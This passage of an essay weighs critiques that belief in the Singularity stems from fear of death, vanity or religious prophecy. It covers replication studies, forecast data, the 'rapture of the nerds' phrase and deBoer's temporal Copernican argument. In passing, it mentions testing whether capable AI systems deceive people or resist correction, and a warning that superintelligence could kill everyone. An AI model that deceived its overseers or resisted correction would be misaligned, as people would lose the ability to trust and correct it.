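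Other attempts to find the effect have also failed. Treger and colleagues ran five studies intended to extend the theory, but none found the basic effect. One was meant to test whether imagining the end of all humanity makes people as defensive as imagining their own death. The result would have been relevant to people who fear the Singularity, but without the basic effect there was nothing to compare it with. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more experiments, with 101 Norwegian and 784 American participants, neither of which found the effect.

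The older literature also looks weaker once analysts allow for journals' preference for positive results. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) puts the typical effect near zero, though its method assumes that all the studies measured an effect of the same size. Some theorists make the subtler claim that thoughts of death push people towards whichever social norm is on their minds. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* reports that the evidence for this claim also shrinks after correction for the same bias.

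One part of the theory has held up in replication. For *Registered Replication Report* (2025), Rife, Lambert and colleagues asked 3,447 students in 11 countries to write about death or dental pain, then gave many of them words with missing letters to complete, such as COFF__, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, or about one extra word for every six people. The difference was greatest when they did the task immediately, although the theorists expect thoughts of death to become more accessible after a delay. So psychologists can make people think about death slightly more, but the large experiments give little reason to believe that people then cling to their worldview.

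Proudfoot wrote before most of these failures, when the theory was much better regarded. Some people may still believe in uploading because they fear death, but critics can no longer treat it as an established law that this fear drives people's convictions. They need evidence about the believers themselves.

### Are the frightened more interested?

If fear of death drives interest in technological immortality, people who fear death more should be more interested in it. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* tested a similar prediction for cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Agreement with the statement "death frightens me" had a correlation of only 0.03 with finding cryonics exciting and intending to look into it, and zero with having already looked into it.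 Wishing to see the future had a stronger correlation with interest, at 0.16, but this still accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

The survey suggests that curiosity matters more than terror, at least among people who have mostly not signed up for anything. A Freudian would object that the fear is unconscious, so asking people about it is useless. If that is right, the critic also needs another way to detect the fear, and can't use willingness to believe in the Singularity as proof of it.

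The evidence from studies of mind uploading is also mixed. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues took differences in death anxiety into account in one of their studies, but their main findings were about sexual disgust, concern with purity and familiarity with science fiction. People who are used to the idea from films and novels condemn mind uploading less. This fits Heylighen's suggestion that culture is enough to explain the belief, although the culture includes science fiction as well as religion.

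Religious belief itself has the opposite association. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, those who believed in an afterlife were less approving of mind uploading, as were those who felt that their lives mattered. Perhaps people who already expect to live on after death feel less need for uploading. They may also believe that engineers should not interfere with souls, which would lower their approval too.

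*Natural but not supernatural literal immortality affirmation* offers the most direct support for Metzinger's placebo, in an experiment with 360 atheists. Some read about an afterlife and others about medicine that could extend life indefinitely, and some in each group were then reminded of death. The reminder made atheists defend their secular worldview more strongly if they had read about the afterlife, but not if they had read about medicine. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, similarly report that afterlife belief and support for life extension affect each other, as though one could replace the other.

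These results are what one would expect if life extension comforted people who have no religion. But the experiment with atheists relies on the effect that 21 laboratories could not find. It is also small, with about 90 people in each of its four groups, and showing that an effect has disappeared takes more participants than finding it. The experiment would be worth repeating on the scale of Many Labs 4.

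### Dates just inside a lifetime

One claim about motive can be checked against public records. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that people who predicted mind uploading tended to expect it around the time they would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, described her observation in a 2007 blog post, along with a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau. He named after them the "Maes-Garreau" conjecture that forecasters put the event at about the latest date they can still hope to see.

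Some predictions do fall near the end of the predictor's likely lifespan. Good, born in 1916, expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century, when he would be 84. Vinge, born in 1944, gave 2030 as his latest date, when he would have been 86. But Bostrom, born in 1973, expected superintelligence by the time he was about 60, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity. A critic can therefore support or undermine the pattern by choosing which famous names to cite.

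Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the conjecture more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Where they could, Armstrong and Sotala compared this date with the forecaster's life expectancy. If Kelly were right, the dates should have bunched shortly before the forecasters could expect to die, but they were widely scattered.

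More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. A habit of saying "in twenty years" can look like the Maes-Garreau pattern, because a 57-year-old who always says it will name a date near the end of an average life. Comparing forecasters of different ages helps distinguish the two explanations. If everyone expects to live to 80 and predicts AI just in time, a 30-year-old should put it about fifty years away and a 60-year-old about twenty. If forecasters just tend to say twenty years, age should make no difference.

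AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later looked at the same collection and found almost no relation between forecasters' ages and how far off they thought AI was. Its founder, Katja Grace, also reported that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet for the 2012 paper, so they had no basis for a much-repeated finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. They agreed that this was an error, though it did not involve the comparison with lifespans.

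The test counts against one kind of wishful thinking, but believers could still be wishful in other ways. Someone who longs for rescue has no reason to choose the last date they could live to see, and would presumably prefer next year. The conjecture also barely applies to people who expect AGI soon. A 30-year-old researcher who expects it within five years would live to see it even if the forecast were wrong by decades.

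### An idea that flatters clever people

Wishful thinking does not obviously explain why some people expect AI to kill them, so critics have looked for another motive. In *The Great AI Swindle*, an essay for Edge, Dylan Evans (2015) proposes vanity. He does not deny that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but he thinks other risks are more pressing and more probable. In his view, very intelligent people worry about this one because it "panders to their narcissism" to see themselves among the few who might save humanity. He adds that some of them make a good living by persuading rich donors that the danger is real and that they are the best people to deal with it.

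Evans also thinks advocates rely on a bad argument, known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with more money. Pascal doubts it, so the stranger raises the offer. If the wallet holds £100 and Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the stranger is honest, handing it over has a positive expected return once the stranger promises more than £100 billion. The stranger can always promise a larger sum. Evans believes advocates reason in much the same way when they multiply a tiny chance of preventing catastrophe by billions of imaginary future people.

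This is a good objection to anyone whose case depends on tiny probabilities. It does not apply to Soares, who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not. A critic has to show that his estimate is wrong, and calling him vain does not do that.

On the question of money, Evans pointed out that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would not endorse any of the organisations working on the problem. That evidence soon weakened, because Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, began funding research on AI risk the same year. His question about who benefits is still fair, but it applies equally to people who make a living by building AI and assuring the public that it is safe. Some of those who worry about AI, such as Henry, also donate money because of their belief.

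Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made the charge more entertainingly in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Some of his arguments were about whether the idea is true. He argued, for example, that intelligence may not bring as much power as people fear, since Einstein was much cleverer than a cat but would still have had trouble getting an unwilling one into a carrier. But much of the talk took what he called the outside view, judging ideas by the people who hold them and how they behave. In his example, if strangers in robes come to your door and say a UFO is on its way, you may not be able to refute them, but you can tell that they belong to a cult.

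Cegłowski thought that, from the outside, the worry about superintelligence looked like a grandiose belief that gave programmers the leading part in history. He compared it to string theory, as something clever people enjoy thinking about but cannot test. The comparison was apt in 2016, but it is less so now that researchers can test whether capable systems deceive people or resist correction.

Matthew Graves replied on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog in January 2017. He acknowledged that most people who have expected the world to be transformed were wrong, and that many of them harmed themselves by acting on that belief. He then answered Cegłowski's technical objections one by one, which is the right approach. The outside view saves time when a claim is hard to check and little depends on it, as with the visitors in robes, but it is a poor substitute for checking when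 the stakes are high and anyone can read the arguments.

Vanity could also explain the beliefs of surgeons and climate scientists, who may enjoy feeling that lives depend on them and are often right that they do. If people are attracted to the worry by the pleasure of belonging to a far-sighted few, it should lose its appeal as it becomes common.

### The debunking argument

Philosophers call an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining its cause a debunking argument. Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), reduces the basic form to two premises: a certain process explains why someone holds the belief, and that process does not track the truth. For the Singularity, the full argument would run roughly like this:

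1. People believe in the Singularity mainly because they want to escape death, or to matter.
2. They would have that wish, and so the belief, whether or not the Singularity was coming.
3. A belief formed in this way is unjustified unless the believer also has independent evidence for it.
4. Believers in the Singularity have no such evidence.
5. Their belief is therefore unjustified.

The belief could be true even if the conclusion holds, and a critic needs all four premises to reach even that conclusion. The first is a claim about psychology, and there is little evidence for it so far. The second is plausible for anyone the first describes. The third is hard to reject, but its exception matters. A scientist who wants a drug to work because it would make her rich can still have a sound clinical trial.

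The objection depends on its fourth premise, which psychology cannot establish. To establish it, a critic has to show that the arguments about computing power, self-improvement and the brain fail. A critic who has done that can reject the belief without a theory about motives, though such a theory may still help explain why others accept it.

Motives do affect how much weight to give a person's word. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and a forecaster tells you that it will. If the forecaster would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 20% when it was false, your estimate should rise to about 31%. If the forecaster longs for AGI and would say so 90% of the time either way, you have learned nothing and should stay at 10%. Discovering the wish is a reason to go below 10% only if your original figure already included some credit for the number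 of clever people who believe AGI will arrive by then.

The argument is therefore strongest against claims that rest on little besides hope, such as Proudfoot's examples that a copy of your mind would be you, that future machines will want to resurrect the dead, and that life as software will be blissful. It is weakest against claims that can be checked against public results, because a test of an AI system comes out the same whether or not its builders fear death. Such results are evidence of what machines can do, but they have no bearing on whether a copy of Kurzweil would be the same person.

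Sceptics also have motives for what they believe. Someone with a mortgage, small children and a hard-won profession has good reason to hope that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty. Fear of death would explain a refusal to believe in a fatal AI at least as well as it would explain belief in a benevolent one. Freddie deBoer regards belief in AI's transforming power as emotional, but a believer could say the same of deBoer's confidence that ordinary life will go on.

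Alan Turing anticipated this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he discussed the objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that people should hope and believe they are impossible. He suspected this feeling was strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more highly than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. Cegłowski, by contrast, thought cleverness made people prone to believe in superintelligence. Instead of trying to refute the objection, Turing said the people who felt this way needed consolation, and suggested they might find it in the transmigration of souls.

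## Comparison with religious prophecy

Freud and Proudfoot explained belief by what believers want. Other critics point out that believers in the Singularity tell a story similar to one Christians have told for two thousand years, in which the present age is about to end, the dead will rise, and people with new bodies will live in a perfect world. Some of these critics conclude that the Singularity is no more likely than the Second Coming. Scholars of religion have studied the resemblance in more detail, and the more careful ones do not draw that conclusion.

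### How a joke became a dismissal

The shortest version of the comparison is "the rapture of the nerds". In the Rapture, which many American evangelicals expect, Christ takes living believers up from the earth to meet him in the air. Transhumanists made jokes like this before their critics did. The Extropians, a Californian group with a busy mailing list in the 1990s, had a humorous dictionary called Godling's Glossary. Its entry for the Singularity begins "The Techno-Rapture". *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (Krüger, 2021) uses the entry as an epigraph. Crosby's mock creed *A Protestation of Faith*, which appeared on the mailing list in November 1996, includes the line "We believe in the Singularity Allmighty".

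Others on the list were serious. One complained that the Singularity had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Another, who signed as Lyle, thought the idea had biblical roots and counted this in its favour, because science had also grown up in Christian Europe.

The phrase "the Rapture for nerds", which critics now use for the Singularity, probably comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where SF Encyclopedia records a character using it. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with the first use. But in the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where. The novel is therefore the earliest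 use anyone has identified, but it may not be the first.

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, "the Rapture for nerds" is a character's sneer at the Outwarders, people who have turned themselves into software. Most people who repeat the line omit that the Outwarders turn out to have been right, since they got their Rapture and are conscious.

A year after the novel came out, Williams reported in *On our way to the technorapture* (1999) that the Extropians still used their own version "jokingly". By the time the novelist Cory Doctorow wrote about the subject for Locus (2007), the wording had changed from "for nerds" to "of the nerds". Doctorow credited MacLeod and called the Singularity an apocalypse "that ends the human race in rapture and joy". He and Stross used the phrase as the title of a comic novel in 2012. Neither was hostile to the idea; Stross called himself "a skeptic,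 not a hater", and Doctorow found parts of the story exciting.

Journalists used the phrase less fondly. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called the Singularity "nothing more, or less, than the rapture for nerds". It argued that sixty years of AI research gave no sign that machines were about to outsmart people, which was a reasonable thing to check but unrelated to the Rapture. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes those who hope for superintelligence and those who dread it as two cults, both accidental products of science fiction. By then the phrase was familiar enough for writers to use it as a joke without explaining it.

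### Apocalyptic AI, feature by feature

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has made the most detailed comparison. *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the article that introduced it, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci later added a fourth, a belief that the world is split in two. His ancient sources include 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation. His modern sources are mainly two books by Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

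*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) and *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) match the Singularity with religious prophecy roughly as follows.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A world split in two | Good struggles against evil | Minds are valuable and bodies hold them back |
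| Alienation | Good people suffer while evil rules | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die; for Moravec the worst of it is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" |
| A new world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Moravec's "Mind Fire" sweeps across the universe; Kurzweil's universe is "waking up" |
| Purified bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds, and Kurzweil thinks "a virtual body will do just fine" |
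| Resurrection | The dead rise | Later minds simulate the dead so well that the copies are as good as the originals |
| Certainty | God has fixed the plan | Evolution and exponential progress make the outcome inevitable |

Geraci also finds the same order of events in Revelation and *Robot*. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces the world. In *Robot*, machines first support humanity in what Moravec calls a "comfortable tribalism", rather like Eden, and software later replaces biological life.

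Resurrection is a very close match, and Kurzweil himself has written of a "spiritual quest" and of the need for a new religion. The split between mind and body is a looser match. Apocalyptic writers blamed the world's misery on sin and wicked empires and expected a judgement, whereas Moravec blames slow neurons, which are nobody's fault. The salvation is also odd, because the preface to *Mind Children* imagines a world in which humanity's own artificial children have swept it away. Krüger thinks human immortality is only "a welcome side effect" in books like *Mind Children*, whose real subject is the machines.

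Geraci concedes that other authors fit the comparison with religious prophecy less well. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, wants people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Good's intelligence explosion fits even less well because it doesn't include an afterlife.

Geraci believes that Moravec and Kurzweil's ideas grew out of Jewish and Christian ones, rather than merely resembling them. He supports this with a comparison to Japan, where popular writing about robots has drawn on Shinto and Buddhism. Factories there held Shinto rituals when they installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". Japanese books about robots do not promise an escape from the body. This suggests that a country's religious past affects the stories its engineers tell, although Japan and the United States differ in too many other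 ways for the comparison to prove it. Heylighen's suspicion that atheists reinterpret the afterlife scientifically also suggests a religious influence.

But Geraci does not claim that this makes the forecast false. He thinks the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence what the public expects and what governments fund. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci says lobbying by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending. William Sims Bainbridge, who ran a programme at the US National Science Foundation, was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book of this kind. Yet many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci they had never discussed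 Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before he visited.

Geraci calls transhumanism of this kind an "authentic fake", a term he takes from the historian of religions David Chidester. Chidester used it for a fraudulent set of practices that still does what a religion does, such as giving people a community and a sense of purpose. Geraci's point is that the community and the purpose are real. He notes the complaint that such beliefs distract from the problems of contemporary life, and thinks it remains to be seen whether they will.

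### Kurzweil and the Christian bestsellers

Kurzweil's timetable also resembles the one in Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). Jesus had said that "this generation" would not pass away before the end came. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, and suggested that the end could come within forty years or so. The Rapture would happen first, followed by seven years of tribulation and Christ's thousand-year reign. Then Christ would pull apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth.

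Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, with the Singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through matter and reorganises it for computing. He also discusses the suggestion that advanced civilisations eventually leave this universe for one they have made, which would resemble the rapture. Both authors expect the great change within about a generation, divide it into stages and think people can know the stages in advance.

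Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about who brings about the transformation they predict. In Lindsey's book, people can do little except accept Jesus before it is too late, and technology mostly gives them deadlier weapons. In Kurzweil's, engineers do the work until their machines take over. Other Christian authors are closer to Kurzweil on some points and further from him on others. Rob Bell, in *Love Wins* (2011), says that God wants human partners in remaking this world, and he shares Kurzweil's confidence that things will turn out well. Rick Warren's *The Purpose Driven Life*, which sold more than 30 million copies, calls it futile to speculate about when Christ will return and describes the wish to become a god as Satan's oldest temptation.

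Lindsey's forty years ran out in 1988. Warren and Bell can't fail in that way because they give no dates, an approach Christians have often adopted since the first century when the end did not come. Disappointed prophets usually postpone the date, but Kurzweil has so far made his earlier. According to Krüger, he expected in 1999 that humans and machines would have merged by 2099, and in 2005 he moved the transformation up to 2045. This doesn't make 2045 right, but it is a difference between the two stories that the phrase "rapture of the nerds" obscures.

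### From resemblance to rejection

John Horgan has criticised the Singularity as a religious belief for longer than most. In 2008 he was the invited sceptic at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of people he calls "true believers". In IEEE Spectrum that year, he told engineers to work on the world's problems instead of "indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) stands by that sentence but no longer finds the cult funny. ChatGPT surprised him, and some of the world's richest men now hold some version of the belief, and President Trump listens to them.

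Most of Horgan's case does not depend on comparing the Singularity to religion. He objects that AI uses a lot of energy and water, replaces workers and helps governments watch people, all of which would be bad whatever its builders believed. He disputes the prediction itself by arguing that science has stalled, with no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008. The claim about cancer is hard to accept, because immunotherapy drugs approved since 2011 have kept some people alive for years with melanomas that would once have killed them in months. The word "cult" adds only a suggestion that believers are not worth arguing with, which is hard to reconcile with his new view that they must be taken seriously.

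The philosopher Luciano Floridi mocked both sides of the debate about AI in a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon. He described a church of "Singularitarians", who believe that superintelligence is coming and may dominate humanity, and a church of "AItheists", who are certain that no computer could ever really think. He thought both were wasting their time. His most serious charge was that the Singularitarians' belief cannot be refuted, because reason and evidence do not constrain it.

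Some believers have invited Floridi's charge that no evidence could count against belief in the Singularity. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, told the Extropians that every argument against the Singularity "is derived from your merely human mind". If that counted as a reply, no evidence could count against his belief. But Floridi also argued that superintelligence was implausible because nothing in computer science pointed towards it. By that reasoning, new findings in computer science could make it more plausible, so evidence does bear on the belief. Floridi's charge is fair only against forecasts without a date, not against dated ones such as Kurzweil's for the Turing test.

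*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) sets out six stages that most stories of a coming transformation share: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. It finds all six in warnings about superintelligence, with AI researchers as the rescuers. Thelot takes this likeness to indicate that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", a conclusion that Geraci avoids.

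Thelot's stages also fit dangers that were real. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. The case had a flawed present, a prophecy, a threat to life everywhere and, after British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, a time of trials. The rescue was the Montreal Protocol, which diplomats agreed in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. A government that had dismissed the chemists because their story sounded like Revelation would have made a serious mistake. Thelot even illustrates the rescue stage with scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and governments might one day need to divert one.

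Thelot makes a stronger point in asking who will be saved. Apocalyptic stories sort people into those who enter the kingdom and those who don't, and Thelot suspects that only people who can afford the technology will enter the digital one. This question, taken from theology, is worth asking whether or not the Singularity is near.

J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, scholars of religion at the University of Toronto, also use the comparison critically. In their introduction to The Immanent Frame's 2026 forum *Digital intervention*, they ask what the Singularity is "if not an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God". It could be a forecast about software, and their rhetorical question does not rule this out. They argue more persuasively that religious language helps the companies that use it, because people who see AI as a gift from heaven or an approaching fate are less likely to ask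 who designed it or whether it could have been designed differently. They end by observing that most new technologies turn out to be neither everything nor nothing.

Krüger says that his study does not evaluate whether the Singularity is feasible, but a few lines later he writes that it "proves to be a cultural rather than a technological idea". Even a careful scholar can slip from describing how people talk about a prediction to implying that there is nothing else to it. An idea can be both cultural and technological. Space travel was a religious and literary dream long before it was an engineering project, and its feasibility still depended on the engineering.

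### Advocates who reject the label and advocates who welcome it

Most advocates deny that the Singularity is a religious idea. The young Yudkowsky wrote that his views came from the experience of comparing more and less capable minds, "and not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He also rejected the charge of passivity. He wanted people to build transhuman minds as soon as possible, and asked how anyone could get "from there to inactivity". In the same message he claimed to have "looked into the Beyond" and admitted that he could see why his views struck others as religious ecstasy.

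In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it went without saying that superhuman minds would be ethical, but he now warns that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. This can be seen as exchanging heaven for hell, but it is also what one would expect from someone who had thought harder about how such a machine might work.

A less thoughtful denial, Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calls the comparison a smear and says the Singularity is "an ideology based wholly on logic and rationality". No ideology is based wholly on logic, and claiming otherwise tends to make sceptics more suspicious.

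*Rapture of the Nerds, Not*, a blog post that advocates often shared, gives better reasons to reject the comparison. It points out that forecasts of the Singularity describe a mechanism, appeal to evidence and allow for terrible outcomes in which nobody is saved. Revelation also has terrible outcomes, but its believers come through them, whereas an indifferent machine pursuing the planet's resources would not spare the people who had predicted it. This makes it less likely that the forecasts were invented for comfort, since a religion made for that purpose would probably spare its believers.

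The most important difference is that the singularity has a proposed mechanism, which sceptics can challenge. Researchers can measure whether AI systems are getting better at AI research, whereas nobody can measure whether Christ is any closer to returning. If progress stalled for decades, that would count heavily against an intelligence explosion. A proposed mechanism may still not work. Physicists reject perpetual-motion machines by examining their mechanisms, not by pointing out that inventors have always dreamed of free energy.

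Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, does not find the comparison insulting. His *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) replies to Matthew Bailey, who wrote in H+ Magazine that "The Technological Singularity is NOT a Religion!" Bailey worried that religious language would make people take the idea less seriously. Cannon agreed that the Singularity is not in itself a religion, but thought this worry assumed that religion is a weakness. He wrote that for people who feel the weight of religion, "there is nothing more motivating".

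Cannon's idea of faith would answer some of the complaints about waiting for the future. He rejects blind faith that everything will turn out well and recommends trusting that people can bring about a good future by working to reduce the risks. Although he is among the people most willing to use religious language about the future, he is not sure he counts as a believer in the Singularity.

Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist who once worked for the European Space Agency, goes further than Cannon. He founded the Turing Church, which Cannon describes as a discussion group for finding common ground among religiously inclined transhumanists. Prisco hopes that beings with godlike technology will one day bring back the dead, and he considers this idea's resemblance to religion an advantage. The idea is familiar enough that atheists joke about it. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a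 Lot Like Religion*, Epstein recalls his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, remarking that he had always said there was no God, but never said there wouldn't be one in the future.

Some transhumanists, including Prisco and Cannon, describe themselves as religious, so critics who call them believers are agreeing with them. Whether their hopes are realistic is a separate question. Proudfoot's objections to the hope of resurrecting the dead apply to Prisco as much as to Kurzweil.

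### What a resemblance can show

Mocking the Singularity by comparing it to the Rapture only works on people who think the Rapture won't happen. In *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published by First Things, the conservative writer Wesley J. Smith lists his own parallels, including immortal, glorified bodies. He concludes that transhumanists who laugh at Christians are open to the same ridicule, not that both ideas are false. Smith, Lyle and Horgan see much the same resemblance but draw different conclusions from it because they already disagreed about religion.

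A theory's resemblance to religion has misled scientists before. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who gave the Big Bang its name, disliked the theory partly because it sounded to him like Genesis. Pope Pius XII welcomed it in 1951 for much the same reason, which embarrassed Lemaître, who wanted to keep his physics separate from his faith. Observations settled the question in 1965, when astronomers announced the discovery of faint radiation left over from the early universe, which the Big Bang theory explained and Hoyle's alternative did not.

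The Singularity's resemblance to religious prophecy counts against it only if false forecasts sound like prophecy more often than true ones do. Perhaps they do, but a critic would need to count the forecasts to find out. The long record of failed prophecies is a statistical argument and has to be judged as one. Once a critic has taken that record into account, a forecast's similarity to Revelation is not further evidence against it.

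The comparison is more useful for understanding how believers behave. Geraci and Robinson's conference took place in Bedford on the lawn of the Panacea Society, whose members believed the lawn was the original site of the Garden of Eden. Wealthy widows had bought houses nearby. The society campaigned for years to have England's bishops open a sealed box of prophecies, and it posted squares of blessed linen to thousands of sick people around the world. Its last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return. This history raises useful questions about groups that expect the Singularity, such as whether members can disagree with the founder and what they do when a predicted date passes.

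Resemblance to religion varies from group to group. One Facebook group had a practice very like a ritual. It asked supporters to send messages about the Singularity at 8.45pm on the first of every month, because 20:45 matched Kurzweil's date, and believed that this awareness would bring the event sooner. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky once banned discussion of a frightening idea, but readers also argue openly with people who predict doom and with those, like Valentine, who tell them to calm down. Neither group's habits affect how quickly computers improve.

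Familiarity with religious prophecy can also help a critic find the weak parts of Singularity forecasts. Moravec and Kurzweil support their predictions about computing power with decades of measurements, but they have no comparable evidence for the resurrection of the dead. When a forecast includes a long-standing religious promise that engineers have no reason to make, religion is a good explanation for why the forecast includes it.

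## The odds of living at a turning point

The long record of failed prophecies is only statistical evidence about the Singularity, and most critics who mention it give no figures. Freddie deBoer gave one, in an argument that does not depend on how computers work. He holds that a single lifetime is such a small part of human history that anyone who expects the decisive event to happen during their own is probably wrong, and probably flattering themselves.

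### One part in 3,000

In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the assumption that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. DeBoer (2024), in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, proposed that commentators should likewise start by assuming that they do not live in a particularly important period. He estimated that humans have existed for about 250,000 years and assumed that they would last another 50,000. On those figures, someone who lives to 100 is alive for one part in 3,000 of human history, or 0.033%. DeBoer mistakenly wrote .33%, which is ten times too high and understates his case.

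He added that people have every reason to overrate the importance of their own era, and he listed some who do, including Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander. He suggested they ask themselves whether they think their times are important because they want to be important. He did not rule out the idea that we live at a turning point, but he called it "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence".

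The calculation applies only to the chance of living in the most important period in human history, and many other periods could also contain an enormous change. If AI remakes the world in the 2030s and something even greater happens in the year 9000, the people who predicted the Singularity would be right, even though DeBoer would also be right that the 2030s were not the most important time.

His figure also depends on treating all centuries alike. One of his readers compared this to reassuring an airline passenger that only one flight in ten million ends in disaster, when a wing has just come off the plane. The reader was referring to nuclear weapons, which gave people the means to destroy civilisation in an afternoon, something they had lacked for almost all of the past 250,000 years.

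### Years, people or progress

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied the same year in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He first tested the rule on near misses. He thought humanity had probably come closest to destroying itself in 1983, when Soviet computers wrongly reported incoming American missiles and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. DeBoer was a small child then. If such dangers were equally likely in every century, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the worst one fell within his lifetime.

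Alexander's main argument, adapted from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that different kinds of events are spread differently over history. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over years, so deBoer's calculation is correct for them, and the chance that the largest strike in human history falls within a given century is about 0.03%.

The number of great playwrights in a period depends on how many people live in it. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so there is roughly a 7% chance that the best playwright so far is one of them. DeBoer mentioned the 7% himself to show that the present is less crowded than people think, but it is still about 200 times his main figure.

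Alexander thought the Singularity, like other inventions, depends on how much technical and economic progress is taking place. Progress is hard to measure. World output, adjusted for inflation, grew from about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born to about $120 trillion, which would mean that two-thirds of all economic progress had happened in his lifetime. This measure exaggerates recent gains, because an extra hundred bushels of corn transforms the life of a farmer who had ten but hardly matters to one who had ten thousand. Alexander therefore preferred to measure proportional growth, using logarithms, which reduced the share to about 20%.

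DeBoer had argued that progress slowed after about 1970, so Alexander also tried total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. He got 35% for absolute growth and 15% for proportional growth, and took 15% as his best guess of the chance that the greatest single advance so far came within deBoer's lifetime.

To extend this estimate to the Singularity, Alexander used the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity as a change in the economy as large as the arrival of farming or industry. There have been two such changes, so he doubled 15% and got about 30%.

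The 0.033% and the two-thirds come from simple division, but the other figures involve guesswork. The 7% is a demographer's estimate, and Alexander said he got the productivity figures by "eyeballing" a paper. The 15% is a judgement about which measure to trust. The 30% rests on the further assumption that changes of this size keep occurring at the same rate per unit of progress, which two examples are too few to test.

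If turning points arrive at a steady rate, the chance that a lifetime contains at least one depends almost entirely on the choice of measure.

| Changes this large are spread evenly over | Share of history in one lifetime | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.033% | 0.07% |
| People born | 7% | 13% |
| Proportional growth in productivity | 15% | 26% |
| Proportional growth in output | 20% | 33% |
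| Absolute growth in productivity | 35% | 50% |
| Absolute growth in output | 66% | 73% |

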